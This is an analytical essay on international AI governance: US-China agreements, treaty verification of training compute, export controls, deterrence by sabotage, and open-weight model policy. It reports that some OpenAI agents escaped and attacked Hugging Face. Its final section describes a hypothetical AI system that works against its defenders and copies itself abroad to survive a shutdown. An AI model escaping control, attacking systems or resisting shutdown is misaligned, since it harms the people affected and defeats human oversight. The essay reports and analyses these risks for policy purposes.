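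An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could correct the mistake. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and even OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The channel also would not make developers slow down.

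Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

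Trump also said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), but China's record of the meeting adds little detail. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Treating the two as separate is convenient for both governments, but they can't do that with an agreement on pacing, because it would restrict the competition itself.

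### How seriously China takes the danger

Chinese official writing gives less support than it used to to the common argument against slowing down, which is that China never would. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. A summary on its website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and might threaten human survival. It concludes that no country can manage such dangers alone because they cross borders.

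According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

China has also begun to write rules for AI. Its AI safety framework warns that AI may start to accelerate its own development (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). On November 3, the country's economic planning agency announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*). Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Officials in both countries are therefore worried about self-improving AI, which their own companies are trying to build.

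Warnings are easy to issue, and a country that is behind benefits if it can persuade the leader to slow down. Binding standards would be better evidence that its government is concerned about safety. If Beijing made Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI delay releases that failed a safety test, those companies would lose customers, and a government that was only posturing would be unlikely to accept that loss.

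### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
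- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third would mostly produce information, like the first of Amodei's three steps. None of the four would limit speed. The first of the four is the most demanding, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

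*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 includes both, but it works by consensus, so either can block a text, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Britain's institute may be more useful than the declaration. It has already tested leading American and Chinese models, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. The institute also plans to publish draft international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

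### What a treaty would have to check

Some researchers want a treaty that limits the training of new models. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. People could keep using existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

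Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. During that time they use as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could fit in a warehouse, but would need about eight years for the same run.

That protection weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, then after four years the secret cluster could build an equally capable model in 36 days. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict efficiency research, which needs few chips and leaves little for an inspector to see.

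| What inspectors have to establish | How they could do it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips each country has | Track chips from the factory, then count them on site | Older chips are already scattered, and China makes some of its own |
| That there are no secret data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, intelligence, whistleblowers | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
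| What the chips are doing | Operators' declarations, monitoring devices, limits on connections between chips | Some training looks like ordinary use |
| That nobody has moved a model elsewhere | Security against theft, controls on data leaving the site | A model fits on a few hard drives |

The third task is the hardest because a data centre that serves customers uses the same chips as one that trains a new model. In pre-training, however, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, while a small group can answer a customer's question by itself. The draft treaty would therefore let inspectors restrict the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run models but not train large ones.

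Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less reliable. A model spends much of that training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers, and the groups of chips involved need to exchange less data than in pre-training. Developers are also finding ways to spread other kinds of training across poorly connected sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that could compensate for each other's weaknesses. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If the layers failed independently and each missed half of all violations, fewer than 2% would get past all six. But a state that set out to cheat would try to defeat all the layers together, so their failures wouldn't be independent.

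Each country would also worry that the other's inspectors were stealing its secrets. One possible solution is a data centre that both sides helped to build and both trust. Another is a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip, which confirms that the chip is following the rules without revealing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists both among the methods that need an early start. It concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. But without the newer technology, they would have to rely on intrusive inspections, which governments are least likely to accept.

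A rule on how companies use their own models, such as Amodei's proposed speed limit, would be even harder to verify because it would require evaluators inside each company. China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's evaluators into companies such as DeepSeek and Anthropic.

### How much export controls slow China

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike a treaty, these controls don't need Chinese consent. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy was the second-tier H200, which required a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

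The chip controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. If computing power grows fourfold a year and alone determines capability, as the earlier calculation of lead time assumed, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would be 12 × ln 10 / ln 4, or about 20, months behind. A developer four months behind would have about 63% of its rival's computing power.

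Chinese developers probably have much less than that, so they must be closing the gap in other ways. Some train more efficiently, and some learn from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. Limits on chips don't prevent this, though a developer still needs chips to train on the answers and to serve its customers.

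Smuggling also weakens the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one data centre, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. But the chips are spread among many buyers, which makes them much less useful for a large run. The wide range also shows how little anyone knows about where the chips are, which a treaty would need to establish.

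Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips in third countries, which is simpler than smuggling them. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence if they use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (BIS (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

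### Whether the controls feed the race

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute. Critics of the controls argue that they make an agreement less likely because they lead Beijing to believe that Washington wants to win, which raises enmity in the sense used in the 2013 race model. In the critics' view, the controls also push China to make its own chips. Once it can, the United States will have less to offer in a negotiation, and inspectors will have a second supply chain to track.

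In Stafford and colleagues' model, a very hostile state takes more risks when it is somewhat behind than when it is far behind, so controls that leave China a few months behind could create the more dangerous situation. A developer short of chips may also cut back on safety work.

On the other hand, without export controls the race would probably be even closer, and most of the formal models predict that close races are dangerous too. A longer American lead would also give a careful leader more time to work on safety, if it chose to do so. The strongest argument for the controls may be that Washington could use them to bargain. It could offer to sell better chips on condition that they come with monitoring devices and go only to data centres that inspectors can visit.

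### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a third approach. They expect that a state that saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project before it could finish. If every state expects this, none should try to gain that dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They think it already describes relations between the major AI powers.

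A state could escalate sabotage in steps, starting with spying, then secretly corrupting a training run, then openly launching cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and, as a last resort, bombing it. To keep this from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance what would provoke them and build large data centres away from cities.

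The threat of sabotage has to be fairly reliable to deter a state. Suppose a state values AI dominance at 100 points, a sabotaged attempt at −20, and the status quo at 50. If its rival stops the attempt with probability *p*, trying is worth 100 − 120*p* on average, which is less than 50 only if *p* is above about 42%.

One criticism is that a state may not be able to tell when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance may look like ordinary commercial research until very late. If AI began to improve itself quickly inside one company, a rival state might have only weeks to notice. It might also mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. If the chance of such a mistake were 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%.

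Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, and its researchers would still know how they trained it. States that expected an attack would also spread out their data centres, put them underground and keep their progress secret, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

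The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. Mutual assured destruction rests on the threat to strike back after an attack, so a state that is unsure can wait. In an AI race, a state that waits too long loses, so each state has a reason to strike early, and the target may have nuclear weapons. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, raised similar objections in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Katzke and Futerman instead concluded from the same danger of attack that states shouldn't race for dominance.

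Deterrence might still help bring about an agreement. A government that fears sabotage of its data centres has a reason to let in inspectors, who can show that there is nothing to attack. But sabotage cannot remove a model that is already on thousands of computers.

### Why nobody can undo an open release

A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can change the model, block a customer or switch the service off, but it can do none of this to copies of a model whose weights it has published. China couldn't recall those copies by law either, because many are on computers outside the country. The House committee adds that people adapt and rename models and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. It also says that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars of computing power.

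According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so its restraint gave defenders only a little time. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model to attack several large South Korean banks in late September and early October.

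### American companies' use of Chinese models

The two committees' chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were mainly worried about dependence. Their November report compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace it.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two of the companies the lawmakers investigated. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost it at least $5,000 each to run, and estimates that one of them would take six months to replace. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are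 a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models. Both companies run the models on American servers, which makes customers' data much less likely to reach China.

The report recommends finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing developers that copy American models, and building competitive American open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, it also warns that removing Chinese models later would take years. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their point about cost is fair, since the report itself accepts that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive.

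These measures could reduce America's dependence on China, but they would do little about catastrophic misuse. If DoorDash stopped using Qwen, a criminal could still download it. Better American open-weight models would give businesses an alternative, but they would also increase the number of powerful models that anyone can modify.

The Chinese government has more influence over open-weight models than the US government does, because the best ones are Chinese. The committee mentions reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so, perhaps for commercial reasons, that could affect safety more than any American rule on who may use them.

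### Testing before release

A developer can't correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, so many proposals focus on what happens before release. A useful test has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made this assumption in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, they trained one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and this result contributed to the decision to release.

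A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them this material with up to 300 million tokens of text, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method also works less well for hacking, because attackers need mostly the same skills as good programmers.

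Another proposal is to release models in stages. The developer first offers a closed version, or gives it only to defenders, and publishes the weights some months later if nothing goes wrong. Staged release also carries an alignment tax, since customers may choose a rival that publishes immediately. A common rule would solve this only if it covered Chinese developers too.

Tests also need a standard for what is too dangerous. Developers often judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already available. This is reasonable for a single release, but the baseline rises with each one. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last and every developer accepts that, the twentieth will be about 2.5 times as dangerous as the first. A fixed limit avoids this, although a developer will object that it achieves nothing if a rival's model already exceeds it.

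### The case for openness

Open-weight models are cheap, and a hospital or bank can run them without sending private data to another company. They also let outsiders do safety research, including most of the published measurements of the alignment tax.

Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect open models and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hugging Face's defence against the July attack supports this argument, since it used an open-weight model from Zhipu, the company whose newer model worries the House committee.

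Openness also spreads power. Qiushi cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. If only closed models existed, much of the world would depend on a handful of American companies, which could raise prices or cut off access. China has an interest in this argument, because countries that reject American models may adopt Chinese ones. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

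Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous models to be open. A small hospital can summarise its records with a year-old model. The exception is cybersecurity, where defenders need a model about as good as the attacker's, but a developer could give them early access without publishing the weights. So there is a good case for leaving most models unrestricted and testing the few that approach a dangerous level. In 2024 the US Commerce Department decided against restrictions because it saw too little evidence of danger, and recommended monitoring instead. The models it examined were far less capable than those of late 2026.

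### Preparing for models that no rule prevents

If dangerous models are going to spread anyway, governments can prepare for them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. For cyberattacks, that buffer is now several months.

A country can begin preparing alone, because preparation doesn't require a developer to give up its lead or a rival to consent. Britain has started with cybersecurity, after an attack on its work and pensions department that Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. The government added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It also plans to make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

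Biological threats require different measures. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, and public health agencies can look for new diseases in wastewater and stockpile good masks. None of these measures depends on knowing which AI model an attacker used. Screening can still fail, though, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

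Preparation works best against harm that is familiar, limited and slow enough for people to respond. A bank can restore its records from a backup, and a city with spare generators can survive an attack on its power grid. Preparation works less well when many systems fail at once, or when the countries and companies most at risk can't afford it.

Defence offers the least protection against an AI system that is more capable than the defenders and is working against them. Such a system could look for weaknesses they had overlooked and change its plans when they responded. Governments could arrange in advance to shut down data centres in an emergency, which might stop a system that needs thousands of chips in one place. A system that could run on a few chips could survive by copying itself to computers in other countries. Stopping it would then require the cooperation of governments that had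 not yet agreed on any common rule.
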